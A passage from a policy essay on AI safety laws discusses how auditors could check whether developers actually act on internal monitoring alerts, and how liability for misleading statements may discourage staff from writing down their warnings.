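Critics worry that audits turn into paperwork, and the risk is real under a law whose test is whether a developer has "substantially complied". Equifax's security team ordered a fix for the flaw that led to its breach, but the flaw stayed on the servers. An auditor who read only the order would have been satisfied, and would have had to check the servers to find the flaw.

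To test empowerment, an auditor would similarly have to look at past alerts and find out who decided what to do, how long it took, and whether anybody was overruled. A small sample would not be enough. If staff mishandled two of 200 serious alerts in a year, an auditor who picked 20 at random would have only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reading all 200 would take longer, but a company of this size should be able to afford it.

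The laws may also discourage people from putting warnings in writing. All three states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If an executive publicly claims that monitoring is adequate after an employee has said otherwise by e-mail, the e-mail makes good faith harder to prove. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to raise such problems by telephone. Responders would then have fewer records to search when the next alert arrived, and a lack of shared knowledge was already a problem at OpenAI in July.

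Regulators have tried to reduce this fear. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These provisions protect what a company sends to the authorities, but not an internal e-mail that a court orders it to produce. The EU code also requires companies to keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, which makes it harder for them to rely on conversations alone.

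The same legal exposure gives executives a reason to answer warnings properly. A written record naming who accepted the risk and why they chose to continue could help a company show that it acted in good faith. A reply about release dates, like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave, would be much harder to defend in court.
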